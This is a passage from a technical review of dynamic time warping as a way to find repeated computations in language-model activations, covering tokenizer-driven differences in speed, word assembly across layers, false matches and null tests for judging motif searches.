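An alignment based on meaningless similarities could produce values like those in the first column, so we can't conclude from them that ten latent steps complete 80% or 90% of the reasoning. If we picked ten positions in a trace at random and sorted them, the last would fall 10/11, or about 91%, of the way through on average. Kumar and colleagues caution that the method forces positions to increase, so the increase isn't independent evidence of progress. They rely instead on the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

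That difference held up in a regression on 2,119 problems. An increase of one standard deviation in progress went with 31% higher odds of a correct answer (95% interval 21% to 45%). The regression controlled for the benchmark but not for problem difficulty, and harder problems could plausibly lead to both less progress and more errors.

The latent vectors also had little similarity to the embeddings of the words they matched. Their average cosine distance was about 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 means that the vectors are at right angles. Kumar and colleagues calculated this distance from the network's input but the alignment from its final layer. A search on the input vectors would presumably have missed the correspondence in the final layer, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of distance.

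### Reasoning phases that don't line up

Differences in timing also cause problems for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream. Many methods add the same vector at every token. In *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this suits reasoning poorly because reasoning goes through different phases. A vector that helps the model explore ideas may hinder it when it has to check a result.

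The STIR method samples several attempts at each problem and aligns them at blank lines in the text. At each of these points, it subtracts the average hidden state of the unsuccessful attempts from that of the successful ones. This gives a steering vector that STIR can apply later when the model reaches a similar state. Across six benchmarks and four models, STIR raised average accuracy by 1.9% to 7.5% and reduced the number of tokens by up to 35%. The complete method also tests each vector before using it, so these results don't show how well the alignment itself works.

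Blank lines are a natural place to compare attempts, but the same-numbered blank line can fall in different phases of two attempts. If one attempt includes an extra paragraph of checking, its fourth blank line may correspond to the third in another. Using DTW to align the hidden states at blank lines could allow for this, though this is only a conjecture. If two attempts explore and check in different orders, they would still have no correct monotonic alignment.

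### Warping measurements of the text

DTW can also compare a single measurement taken at each token, which avoids the difficulties of high-dimensional vectors. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) tracked two such measurements over the course of a text. Coherence was the average log probability that a separate language model assigned to the tokens so far. Diversity measured how little the text had repeated short word sequences. The paper used DTW without a warping window to compare the curves of 250 machine-written texts with those of 50 human-written ones. It then checked whether texts with closer curves received higher quality ratings from human readers.

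With DTW, the rank correlation was 0.536 for diversity but only 0.146 for coherence. The final value of the diversity curve, without any alignment, had a correlation of 0.511. The difference of 0.025 has a 95% interval from −0.082 to 0.141, so it is unclear whether DTW helps. When Garcés Arias compared only the first 64 or 128 tokens of each text, the final value had the higher correlation in both cases.

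This may be partly because these curves have little detail for DTW to align. Each value summarizes the whole text up to that point, so a single token hardly affects it once the text is a few hundred tokens long. Activations change much more from one token to the next, so warping could help more with them. Still, anyone who runs a warped search on activations should compare it with an equally simple baseline, such as the activation at the last token of each segment.

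### Recurring states without warping

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) search a network's activations for "chunks", which are recurring patterns of activity, but they don't use warping. They propose that a network's activity reflects regularities in its training data.

One method for small recurrent networks groups each neuron's values into a few clusters and writes the network's state at each step as a string of cluster numbers. It then merges neighbouring strings that often occur together, much as a tokenizer builds words out of letters. This is a form of motif discovery, since the resulting chunks can span several steps. But it requires the same states in the same order, and a pattern that stays in each state for twice as long would become a different chunk.

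This procedure is too slow for a large language model, so Wu and colleagues use other methods for Llama 3 8B. One method takes a known word, such as "cheese", and averages the hidden states at the last token of each occurrence. It keeps only the neurons whose values stay close to that average, and counts a new state as an occurrence if its values for those neurons are close enough to the average. These patterns identified the word with few false positives in every layer. They worked even when the tokenizer had split the word differently, because the method uses only the last token.

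The same approach worked on a pattern spread over several sentences. Wu and colleagues averaged the states at the ends of sentences in 20 short stories with the same plot, in which someone goes to a place that serves food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting patterns appeared in 18 new stories with this plot but not in 15 that departed from it. Comparing only sentence endings removes differences in sentence length, which is much of what warping would do. But it works only if the researcher knows where each step ends, and it would not align a story that uses two sentences for a step with one that uses a single sentence.

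Another method needs no labels. Wu and colleagues recorded Llama 3's activations on Jane Austen's *Emma* and learned 2,000 typical vectors for each layer, so that every token's activation was close to one of them. Some of these vectors corresponded to types of token, such as commas and adjectives. The method ignores token order, so it finds recurring states rather than recurring sequences. Its output could serve as the units for a later sequence search, similar to the output of RONDO's first stage.

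Wu and colleagues also tested some of their chunks by grafting, which means replacing part of the network's state with the chunk. In a recurrent network trained on the sequence ABCD, grafting the state for a different position changed the predicted letter as expected. In Llama 3, grafting the pattern for "cheese" made the model more likely to write about cheese, and setting the same neurons to zero could make it avoid the word. Unlike the similarity measurements in the alignment studies, these tests show that the patterns influence the output. But the chunks grafted into Llama 3 came from words chosen in advance. Wu and colleagues interpreted the chunks they found without labels by correlating them with parts of speech, which doesn't show whether the model uses them.

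## How much of a difference in speed comes from the tokenizer?

Wu and colleagues used only the last token of each word, so they could ignore how the tokenizer split it. A warped search uses every token, so splitting a word changes both the length of a segment and the vectors in it. Part or all of a tempo ratio may therefore come from how the tokenizer splits words.

### Why some text takes more tokens

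Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes. The tokenizer's vocabulary starts with single bytes. An algorithm then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text and merges it into a new token. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several.

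BPE tokens don't cross spaces, so the same word always gets the same tokens. The tokenizer therefore can't cause a tempo difference between two exact copies of a phrase. It can cause one when different words fill the same role, such as a common surname and a rare one. Capitalization also affects the token count. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), lowercasing the text reduced tokens per word by 12.7% to 14.4%. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0.

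*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 1.3 tokens per word of web text in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. Gubler warns that such figures are most reliable for comparing tokenizers on a single language. Translations of the same text are a better guide to tempo ratios, because a tempo ratio compares the same content. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in professional translations of English news. The table gives token counts relative to the English original, for the tokenizers with the lowest and highest ratios.

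| Language | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.31 (Mistral Tekken) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| German | 1.29 (Mistral Tekken) | 1.56 (Llama 3) |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral Tekken) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral Tekken) |

French takes more tokens than English partly because the French translations are longer, with 1.18 times as many characters as the English text. The rest of the difference comes from the tokenizers splitting French into shorter tokens, which multiplies the count by a further 1.11 to 1.33, depending on the tokenizer. Token counts also differ between models on the same English text. The tokenizer of the latest Claude models splits the English news into about 84,000 tokens, while the others split it into 52,000 to 54,000.

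*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides tokens per word in each language by tokens per word in English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, it reports a median ratio of 1.88 for African languages, and 8.92 for the N'Ko script. Somide describes this as the ratio of tokens needed for the same meaning, but the formula leaves out how many words each language uses. With a ratio of 1.88, a translation with 30% fewer words than the English original would take about 1.3 times as many tokens. Of the three factors in a tempo ratio, Somide's figure therefore covers only tokenization, while Serval's covers tokenization and wordiness together.

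The kind of text seems to matter less than the language. Somide reports that *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) found almost the same efficiency rankings across different kinds of text, with correlations above 0.97. Gubler found that three recent tokenizers were about equally efficient on code, while GPT-2's was 29% to 51% less efficient.

These averages are a poor guide to the length of a short segment. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that an average number of tokens per word doesn't show how unevenly a tokenizer splits words. In the lower-case Nepali text, Gemma 2's tokenizer kept 30.9% of the words whole and split 31.6% into three or more pieces. Suppose that 85% of English words take one token and the rest take three, independently of one another, for an average of 1.3. A 100-word passage then takes 130 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 5%.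 A five-word phrase takes 6.5 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 25%, so two such phrases will often differ noticeably in length just because of how their words are split.

### How models put words back together

When the tokenizer splits a word, the model starts with several vectors, none of which represents the whole word. The early layers combine them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to work from 2022, which found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer splits it into "Libert" and "arian".

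In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split common words at random into two to five pieces. At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary was closest to the last piece's activation. The closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time at layer 15, and for 93.2% of the words it was the original word in at least one layer.

Words that the tokenizer splits have no vocabulary entry. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's activation into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model repeated 64% of the words when the activations came from layers 5 to 7, but 22.6% of the words failed at every layer. The result depends on using the last piece. A classifier could tell real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy from the last piece, but only 61% from the one before it.

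In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the process by intervention. They ran each word twice, once as a single token and once artificially split into pieces, and called a split successful if its last piece ended up close to the whole word near the final layer. They then used activation patching, replacing activations at the last piece of failed splits with the corresponding activations from successful ones.

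When two splits differed only in the first piece, replacing the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When they differed only in the last piece, replacing the attention output closed 1% of the gap and replacing the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The last piece contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words of two pieces and by layer 6 for words of six pieces. The twelve models tested assembled words in the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

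The two studies place the process at different depths in the same model, probably because Kaplan and colleagues' first test requires the activation to resemble a vocabulary entry, while patching only requires it to contain the information that later layers use.

### What a split does to a warping path

In the earlier toy examples, the slower occurrence repeated each value, and DTW matched the repeats without adding to the distance. When the tokenizer splits a word, the pieces are not copies of the word, so they do add to the distance.

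The sentence "The food is in the folder" has six tokens if each word is one token. Splitting "food" into "fo" and "od", and "folder" into "fo" and "lder", gives eight, for a tempo ratio of 1.33. Busigin and Pinter tested both splits without a surrounding sentence. Near the final layer of Llama 2 7B, the last piece of "folder" had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the whole word, compared with 0.51 for the last piece of "food".

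The other values here are invented. Suppose that near the final layer each "fo" has a similarity of 0.4 with its whole word and with the piece that follows it. No other mismatched pair is more similar than that, and the four unsplit words match exactly. At the embedding layer, suppose that different tokens are at right angles. With the cosine cost, DTW then gives:

- At the embedding layer, each of the four pieces adds 1, for a total of 4.
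- Near the final layer, the pieces of "food" add 0.6 and 0.49, and those of "folder" add 0.6 and 0.06, for a total of 1.75.

The path runs diagonally except for one extra step at each split word, and it ends two positions off the diagonal, so a warping window of 1 would rule it out. The last piece of a split word adds little to the distance once the model has assembled the word, but the earlier pieces still add to it because DTW cannot skip them. LoCoMotif's path can skip a single position, which is enough for "fo", but it can't skip the first three pieces of a four-piece surname all at once.

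### Hidden matches and spurious ones

Splitting a name into several tokens can hide a shared computation. If two prompts require the same lookup about two people, and one name takes four tokens, the extra tokens may make the warped distance between the prompts larger than that of an unrelated pair.

The tokenizer can also create a match between segments with different tasks. Suppose a question about a birthplace and a question about a sum both begin with a name split into four tokens. They have the same pattern of word fragments and complete words, and in early layers the model has to assemble a word at the same point in both. A search might pair them for this reason. They would share a real mechanism, but it would be word assembly rather than the computation of interest.

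A third risk is that a researcher could mistake an effect of spelling for evidence that difficult lookups run slower. Rare names take more tokens, and a model has probably also learned less about the people who have them.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found a weaker persona direction in languages that are rare on the web. The relationship held in Qwen3 32B after a regression controlled for tokens per character, a control included because splitting text into smaller tokens might have explained the result. A study of tempo could include the same kind of control.

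### Running the same text with two splits

A retokenization control tests the tokenizer's contribution directly. The researcher runs one text with its standard tokens and again with an alternative split made from the same vocabulary. The words stay the same, so neither wordiness nor the number of steps that the text calls for can explain a difference. Three measurements are useful:

1. The warped distance between the two runs, compared with distances between unrelated segments of the same lengths. This gives the mismatch that splitting adds.
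2. The shape of the path, compared with the true alignment, which is known from the text.
3. The change in output, such as the difference between the two next-token distributions.

Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so everything before the first altered word is identical in both runs. The distance should be measured from that word onward, because including a long unchanged opening would make the two runs look closer than they are.

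The same manipulation can test a match between different passages. If two matched segments are split into tokens in the same pattern, the researcher can change the split in one of them. If the match disappears but the output stays the same, the match depended on the splitting pattern. Because pairs from the control have a known correct answer, they can also be used to choose a warping window and as a positive case for patching experiments.

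The true alignment is easy to compute. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) computes one to compare models with different tokenizers. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features shared by two models. The alignment algorithm compares the next token from each sequence. If the texts differ, it adds tokens to the shorter side until they match, then keeps the activation of the final token on each side. If one model has the token "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the algorithm pairs "1989" with "9".

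The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 991 for a second pair of models. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji. When alignment fails, the algorithm keeps the part of the text it has already aligned and drops the rest.

*TokenTiming* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses DTW for a similar task in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. This normally requires both models to have the same vocabulary. TokenTiming splits the draft again with the large model's tokenizer and aligns the two token sequences by DTW. It compares tokens by the edit distance between their spellings, so "Law" can pair with both "L" and "aw". A window of 8 worked best among the four settings tested (4, 8, 16 and no limit). The alignment took 0.1% to 0.5% of the running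 time.

In the main comparison, the largest speedup over ordinary decoding was 1.57 times, from two Qwen3 models with identical vocabularies, where DTW should have had little to correct. In a separate test with a large 33-billion-parameter model, a small model with a different vocabulary reached 2.27 times. This shows that DTW can be fast and accurate enough to align tokens, but it was applied to their spellings, not to activations. For a retokenization control, matching the text exactly is safer because the two sequences spell the same string.

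### When the control is fair

The control assumes that the model treats both versions as the same text. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the text into tokens at random. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

All three models were instruction-tuned; base models, which are not, produced nonsense when the input was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that models respond to unusual splits as if the text contained misspellings, and that base models then imitate those misspellings. An alternative split may therefore add a sign of misspelling to the activations, which would increase the distance for reasons unrelated to tempo.

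Results from English don't hold for every language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that random splits reduced Llama 3.1 8B's performance by nearly a quarter on average across 27 languages. Qwen3 8B lost about 11%, and Gemma 3 12B about 10%. Most of the loss remained even when the alternative split had within 5% of the standard number of tokens, so moving the boundaries matters apart from any change in length.

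Moving token boundaries can change a model's accuracy even when the token count stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right. The number 8492079913 takes four tokens whether it is grouped from the left as 849, 207, 991, 3 or from the right as 8, 492, 079, 913. A good control therefore needs a third run with the same token count as the standard run but different boundaries. If that run is as far from the standard run as the longer run is, the distance comes from the boundaries and not from the tempo.

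The choice of words also matters. Busigin and Pinter ranked splits by how close the last piece came to the whole word. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of the top fifth of splits and 24% of the bottom fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changed the predictions, but when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" next, as if "d" had begun a new word.

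Researchers should choose splits that leave the output nearly unchanged. Choosing them by how similar the activations are would be circular, because the warped distance also measures that similarity. Selecting by output favours words whose pieces the model combines well, so it may understate the usual effect of splitting. Researchers also can't turn a rare surname into a single token, because the vocabulary has no such token. On the other hand, the standard pieces of rare names appear in the training data, so an artificial split may disrupt the model's processing more than a natural one.

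The fairest case at present is an instruction-tuned model reading English prose, with a few split words and no altered numbers.

### Taking the tokenizer out of the comparison

Instead of measuring the tokenizer's effect, a researcher can try to remove it before the search. One way is to reduce every word to a single vector, either by averaging its pieces or by keeping only the last. For the sentence about the food and the folder, the same assumed values give these costs:

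| Vectors compared | Lengths | Embedding layer | Near the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 6 and 8 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Average of each word's pieces | 6 and 6 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Last piece of each word | 6 and 6 | 2 | 0.55 |

Both methods bring the tempo ratio down to 1. Averaging does slightly better than the other method for "food" (0.46 against 0.49, where lower is better), which the model failed to assemble into a word. It does clearly worse for "folder" (0.20 against 0.06), which the model did assemble. Averaging also gets worse as the number of pieces grows, because more of the pieces represent fragments.

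Keeping the last piece has better support. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does so for the same reason, and Kaplan and colleagues found that after the first few layers the last piece attends less to the earlier pieces than it would to separate words. But this works only in layers after the model has assembled the word, and only if it has assembled it well. Busigin and Pinter's probe could help to flag badly assembled words. From layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, it ranked a well-assembled word above a badly assembled one 97% of the time in natural text.

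Word-level vectors remove only the first factor of the tempo ratio. The earlier pair with a ratio of 1.8 would still have a ratio of 1.2 from wordiness. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the researcher would first have to choose a unit.

Indexing by characters avoids that choice. Each token keeps its vector, but its time is the position of its last character, so "food" and "od" both fall at character 8 of the sentence. A warping window can then limit the gap in characters instead of tokens. This changes which pairs DTW allows, but the earlier pieces of a split word still add to the distance. Indexing by characters also makes long words count as slow, even when they are a single token.

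The simplest remedy is to correct for the tokenizer after the search. For any match, the researcher can count the words and tokens in both segments and divide the observed tempo ratio by the ratio of tokens per word. In the example, both ratios are 8/6, so the result is 1 and the tokenizer accounts for the whole difference in speed. Counts from the segments themselves are much better for this than language averages, but they don't show where in a segment the extra tokens fall, and they can't recover a match that the search missed.

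For a first search in English, using the last piece of each word from a middle layer looks like the best choice, followed by a second pass over all tokens in the matching segments. No study has compared these remedies in a warped search. The second pass matters because part of the computation happens at the earlier pieces. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the three middle pieces of five-piece words, the similarity between the last piece and the whole word fell by up to 21%.

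## When does warping match computations that differ?

A match is a false merge if the model did different things in the two segments, and correcting the tempo ratio for tokenization doesn't rule this out. Some false merges occur because a DTW path can repeat a position without adding to the distance. Others occur because the search compares so many pairs along so many paths that some unrelated segments are bound to look close.

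### How the number of repeats disappears

The DTW distance between the sequences *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, *c* is zero, where *a*, *b* and *c* are three different activations. The path (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,5) pairs the single *b* with all three copies. Every pair on this path joins equal activations, so its total is zero, the lowest any path can have. A warping window of 2 is enough to allow this path. Segments of equal length, the only kind that SWAMP compares, can also be at distance zero when they differ, as *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*, *c* are.

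*Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (Jain, 2019) proves that two sequences have a DTW distance of zero if and only if they have the same condensed form, which is what remains after replacing each run of equal neighbours with a single copy. A warping path stretches both sequences to the same length by repeating positions. If the distance is zero, some path makes the stretched sequences identical, and since stretching doesn't change a condensed form, the originals must have the same one. Conversely, if the condensed forms are the same, a path can pair each run with its counterpart, so every matched pair is equal and the distance is zero.

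Repeats can still affect the DTW distance. Each copy of a value adds to the distance when the other sequence has a different value there, as in the earlier triangle inequality example. Jain proves that repeating a position never brings a sequence closer to another sequence. So repeats don't affect an exact match but can increase the distance of an inexact one, and a slow occurrence of a computation can rank below a fast one even if the model passes through the same states in both.

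Whether losing the count matters depends on what the repeats represent. If the model stays in one state for three tokens because the phrase is wordy, ignoring the repeats is the reason to use warping. But if each *b* is a failed attempt at a problem, warping matches a segment with one failure to a segment with three. In a counting task, the number of repeats is the answer. If every relation in the earlier family stories left the same activation, warping could not distinguish a chain of five from a chain of two.

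Only neighbouring copies disappear in this way. Suppose each attempt consists of two states, *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, and the sequence ends with *c* = 5. The DTW distance between a sequence with two attempts (0, 2, 0, 2, 5) and a sequence with one (0, 2, 5) is 4. However, if a researcher summarizes each attempt as one vector, for example by keeping the last token of every sentence, the attempts become neighbouring copies again.

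### Do repeated steps leave the same activation?

One argument for warping is that a language model rarely produces the same activation twice in a row. Each token can draw on all the earlier ones, so the third *b* has a different context from the first. The best evidence for this comes from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026). Venkatesh asked five small Llama and Qwen models how many times a word appears in a list such as "apple apple apple", where each word was a single token.

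Venkatesh then trained a linear probe at each layer, a regression that predicts the count from the activation at the prompt's last token. Venkatesh used 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeats and tested each probe on a prompt left out of its training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes did no better than chance at the embedding layer but explained over 99% of the variance in the count at every later layer. In the early layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, they explained only about 70% to 90%.

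These results show that the number of repeats affects later activations. They don't show how much the activations differ from one repeat to the next, because the probe used activations from the end of the prompt, not from the repeated words. Prompts with more repeats are also longer, so the probe may have detected length instead of a count. This makes little difference for warping, since either a count or the length would keep the activations from being identical.

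A bigger problem is that a probe can read a difference too small to affect a distance. Suppose that each repeat moves the activation by a small step *ε* in the same direction. Pairing one *b* with *k* repeats then adds

$$\varepsilon^2\,(0 + 1 + 4 + \dots + (k-1)^2),$$

which is 5*ε*² for three repeats and 285*ε*² for ten. If *ε* is 0.05, ten repeats add about 0.7. If the tokens in a genuine match typically have a squared distance of 1 each, the difference between one repeat and ten costs less than one ordinary pair of tokens. A probe could still recover the count perfectly.

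The differences may also shrink as the run gets longer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final representations of two different sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, and reports this collapse in Gemma 7B. The proof uses sequences that end in a repeated token. In a simplified case, suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over one *a* and *n* copies of *b*, so its output is (*a* + *nb*)/(*n* + 1). Adding another *b* changes the output by (*b* − *a*)/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is a sixth of the gap between *a* and *b* when *n* is 1, but less than a ten-thousandth when *n* is 99. Warping should therefore distinguish one attempt from two more easily than 20 from 21.

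Even if activations contain the count, the model may not use it. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" for a list of ten apples. Venkatesh traced the error to one MLP block, 87.5% of the way through the network, which wrote the same wrong answer for lists of different lengths, and disabling the block changed the output. If a search merged lists of ten and twelve apples in this model, the merge would misrepresent what the activations represent but arguably capture how the model reached its answer.

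To test whether warping merges different counts at a given layer, a researcher could compare warped distances in two sets of prompts, one varying only the number of repeats and the other only the wording. If the distances are smaller in the first set, a search will merge prompts with different counts before it matches differently worded prompts with the same count. The researcher would then have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses the count.

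### Long runs, flat stretches and shared words

False merges can also occur when nothing repeats exactly. *Dynamic State Warping* (Gong and Chen, 2017) gives an example from a standard dataset of an actress's hand movements. In one class she draws a gun from a holster, and in the other she doesn't. DTW aligned a recording from each class almost perfectly and so missed the two brief stretches where they differ. It also paired a single point in one recording with nearly a whole subsequence of the other.

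Researchers call such a point a singularity. *Deep Time Warping for Multiple Time Series Alignment* (2025) explains that singularities arise when DTW warps the time axis to account for a difference in values. But they aren't always errors. *Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind Time Series* (2021) argues that similar but non-identical recordings of the solar wind can't be aligned well without them. A slow computation may likewise hold one state for several tokens, so a singularity is a reason to inspect a match rather than reject it.

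Dividing the DTW distance by the number of pairs in the path makes long runs more harmful. The sequences 0, 2, 5 and 0, 2, 3 have a distance of 4 over three pairs, or 1.33 per pair. If the second sequence has ten 2s instead of one, the distance is still 4, but the path has twelve pairs and the average falls to 0.33. The sequence with the long run therefore ranks as a much closer match.

Flat stretches, where the values hardly change, match one another easily because they contain little that could differ. When Alaee and colleagues searched a recording of hand movements by Euclidean distance, the motif was the resting position before two different gestures. In recordings from a gyroscope worn on the hip, it paired someone sitting up with someone standing up. They note that the Euclidean motifs from several unrelated fields were all simple and looked alike. DTW did better on these recordings,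 finding a repeated gesture and two periods of walking downstairs. This is probably because repeats of a complex pattern are often slightly out of step, so warping reduces the distance between them more than it reduces the distance between two flat stretches.

DTW still assigns a distance near zero to flat stretches of different lengths, and language models may produce many of them. *Seq-VCR* (2024) describes a loss of diversity among a transformer's internal representations, particularly in tasks that require complex reasoning. If the tokens in a passage of reasoning have similar activations, the passage is a flat stretch in the data that a motif search compares. The link from this loss of diversity to flat stretches is an inference, because the study measured diversity over whole sequences, not short segments.

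Two activations can also be similar because the model barely distinguishes their tokens. *TIDE* (2026) reports that different tokens a model has learned poorly can have nearly the same hidden states as each other through most of the network. The effect was strongest for numerical tokens, whose states stayed close even in the final layer. A search could therefore match two worked sums because their numbers have similar hidden states, whether or not the model added them in the same way.

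Finally, a match may reflect shared words. If several counting prompts contain the same instruction, a search across them would probably return that instruction as its best motif. A match is more misleading when the same phrase has different roles. "The capital of France" may be the question in one prompt and a passing detail in another, and only the first requires the model to produce the answer.

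### How many matches to expect by chance

Warping makes unrelated segments look closer because it chooses the best of many possible paths. A table of ten rows and ten columns has 1,462,563 unrestricted warping paths. The number of paths to a cell is the sum of the numbers for its three preceding neighbours, which gives 3 paths for a two-by-two table, 13 for three by three and 63 for four by four. Most paths share many cells, so choosing the best one isn't equivalent to having a million independent chances of a match. Narrowing the warping window to 1 helps by reducing the number of paths in the ten-by-ten table to 110,771.

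An artificial case shows how much this matters. Suppose that every token puts the model in one of *k* states, chosen at random, and compare two segments of *m* tokens. They match position by position with probability 1/*k*^*m*. Their DTW distance is zero if they have the same condensed form, which happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{k^{2m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} k(k-1)^{j-1} \binom{m-1}{j-1}^2.$$

Here *j* is the number of runs. There are $k(k-1)^{j-1}$ condensed forms with *j* runs, and each can come from $\binom{m-1}{j-1}$ different segments. The square appears because both segments must have that form. For segments of ten tokens, the formula gives:

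| | Two states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an exact match without warping | 0.1% | 0.1 in a billion |
| Chance of a DTW distance of zero | 9.3% | 1.5 in a billion |
| Expected matches in five billion pairs, without warping | 4.9 million | 0.5 |
| Expected matches in five billion pairs, with DTW | 464 million | 7 |

A sequence of 100,000 tokens has roughly five billion pairs. With ten states, we would expect about seven of them to be perfect warped matches in pure noise. These figures don't carry over to a language model, because real activations don't fall into ten discrete states and real text isn't random. But they show that even a distance of zero isn't evidence of a shared computation until we know how many such matches to expect by chance.

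### The eye-writing experiment

Alaee and colleagues tested whether SWAMP finds true repetitions when the data also contain similar patterns. Their data came from a person who spelled words with eye movements, as someone with locked-in syndrome might. The code has nine symbols: eight compass directions and a blink. The Japanese word for "moth" is spelled left, right, down, left, upper right, lower left, blink.

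The vocabulary had 150 words, and the same person performed each word three times. Alaee and colleagues joined words into random sentences in which exactly one word occurred twice, and the search had to find that word. The person looked straight ahead at the start and end of each word, so joining the words left no obvious breaks. The sentences had 8, 16, 32 or 64 words, and the test had 100 runs. Every word was 600 values long, but each run gave the search a random segment length between 540 and 660 instead of the exact length. SWAMP used a warping window of 24 values, or 4% of a word.

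Alaee and colleagues plot the success rates but don't give the numbers. They conclude that Euclidean distance and DTW both did much better than guessing, and that DTW was clearly better than Euclidean distance. Guessing is easy to beat because only one pair of words in each sentence is correct, and a sentence of 8 words has 28 pairs while one of 64 words has 2,016.

Some of the errors came from real similarities in the data rather than from the distance. The search sometimes paired the end of one word and the start of the next with a similar combination elsewhere. Alaee and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence containing "wombat", "mangos" and "batman" in that order, where the letters "batman" occur twice, once across the boundary between the first two words. With only nine symbols, such matches are fairly likely. Other errors occurred because the search used only one axis of the eye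 movements, on which two different words could look more alike than two performances of the same word. Alaee and colleagues also note that a model built specifically for this data, which also used linguistic information, classified only 81.2% of words correctly.

A language model's activations could produce the same kind of accidental match. The end of one step followed by the beginning of the next may resemble a complete step elsewhere, and a researcher usually doesn't know where the steps begin and end. Searching all coordinates of the activations should prevent many of the errors that came from using a single axis, but not matches across a boundary between steps, because those sequences really are alike.

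In *Time series motifs discovery under DTW*, the journal version of the same work, Alaee et al. add a test with planted patterns. They hid two examples of the same combined movement, taken from recordings of a fork feeding a dummy, in each of 100 random walks of four different lengths. With a window of 8, DTW again clearly outperformed Euclidean distance. They warn that a random walk can take any shape, so it may by chance contain a pair similar enough to be the motif.

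Both experiments support using warping when a repetition exists. But every sentence and every random walk contained one, so the tests don't measure how small a distance SWAMP would report if there were no repetition.

### Comparing a match with a null

To judge a match, a researcher has to know what the same search returns when no computation repeats. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability methods in general by applying them to many randomized versions of the network and checking whether the explanation of the real network fits better than the explanations of the random ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes significance tests against random or naive baselines as a common strategy.

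A network with newly randomized weights is a useful null for motif search because it still gives identical tokens identical embeddings, so any motif that also appears in it probably comes from repeated text. But the random network's activations may differ from the trained network's in how smoothly they change from token to token, which would make distances in the two networks hard to compare.

Another null could start from the trained network's own activations. Write the activation at token *t* as

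$$x_t = \mu(w_t) + e_t,$$

where $\mu(w_t)$ is the average activation of the token $w_t$ at that layer over a large body of text, and $e_t$ is the part due to context. Leave the averages in place, cut the remainders into blocks of a few tokens, and shuffle the blocks. The shuffled data have the same tokens in the same order, and the remainders still change smoothly except where blocks meet. The blocks must be shorter than the motif, since otherwise a whole computation could survive the shuffle. This design is a suggestion that seems not to have been tried on activations.

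The researcher then runs the whole search on each of *B* null datasets. If *D* is the smallest distance in the real data and $D_i$ the smallest in null dataset *i*, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : D_i \le D\}}{B+1}.$$

Each null search also minimizes over all pairs and all paths, so this p-value already accounts for both. It doesn't account for trying several layers or segment lengths. Searching 32 layers at five lengths makes 160 tests, and dividing a 5% threshold by 160 gives about 0.03%. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 3,199 null datasets. It takes less work to run all 160 searches on each of perhaps 99 null datasets, put the results on a common scale, and keep the most extreme one from each dataset.

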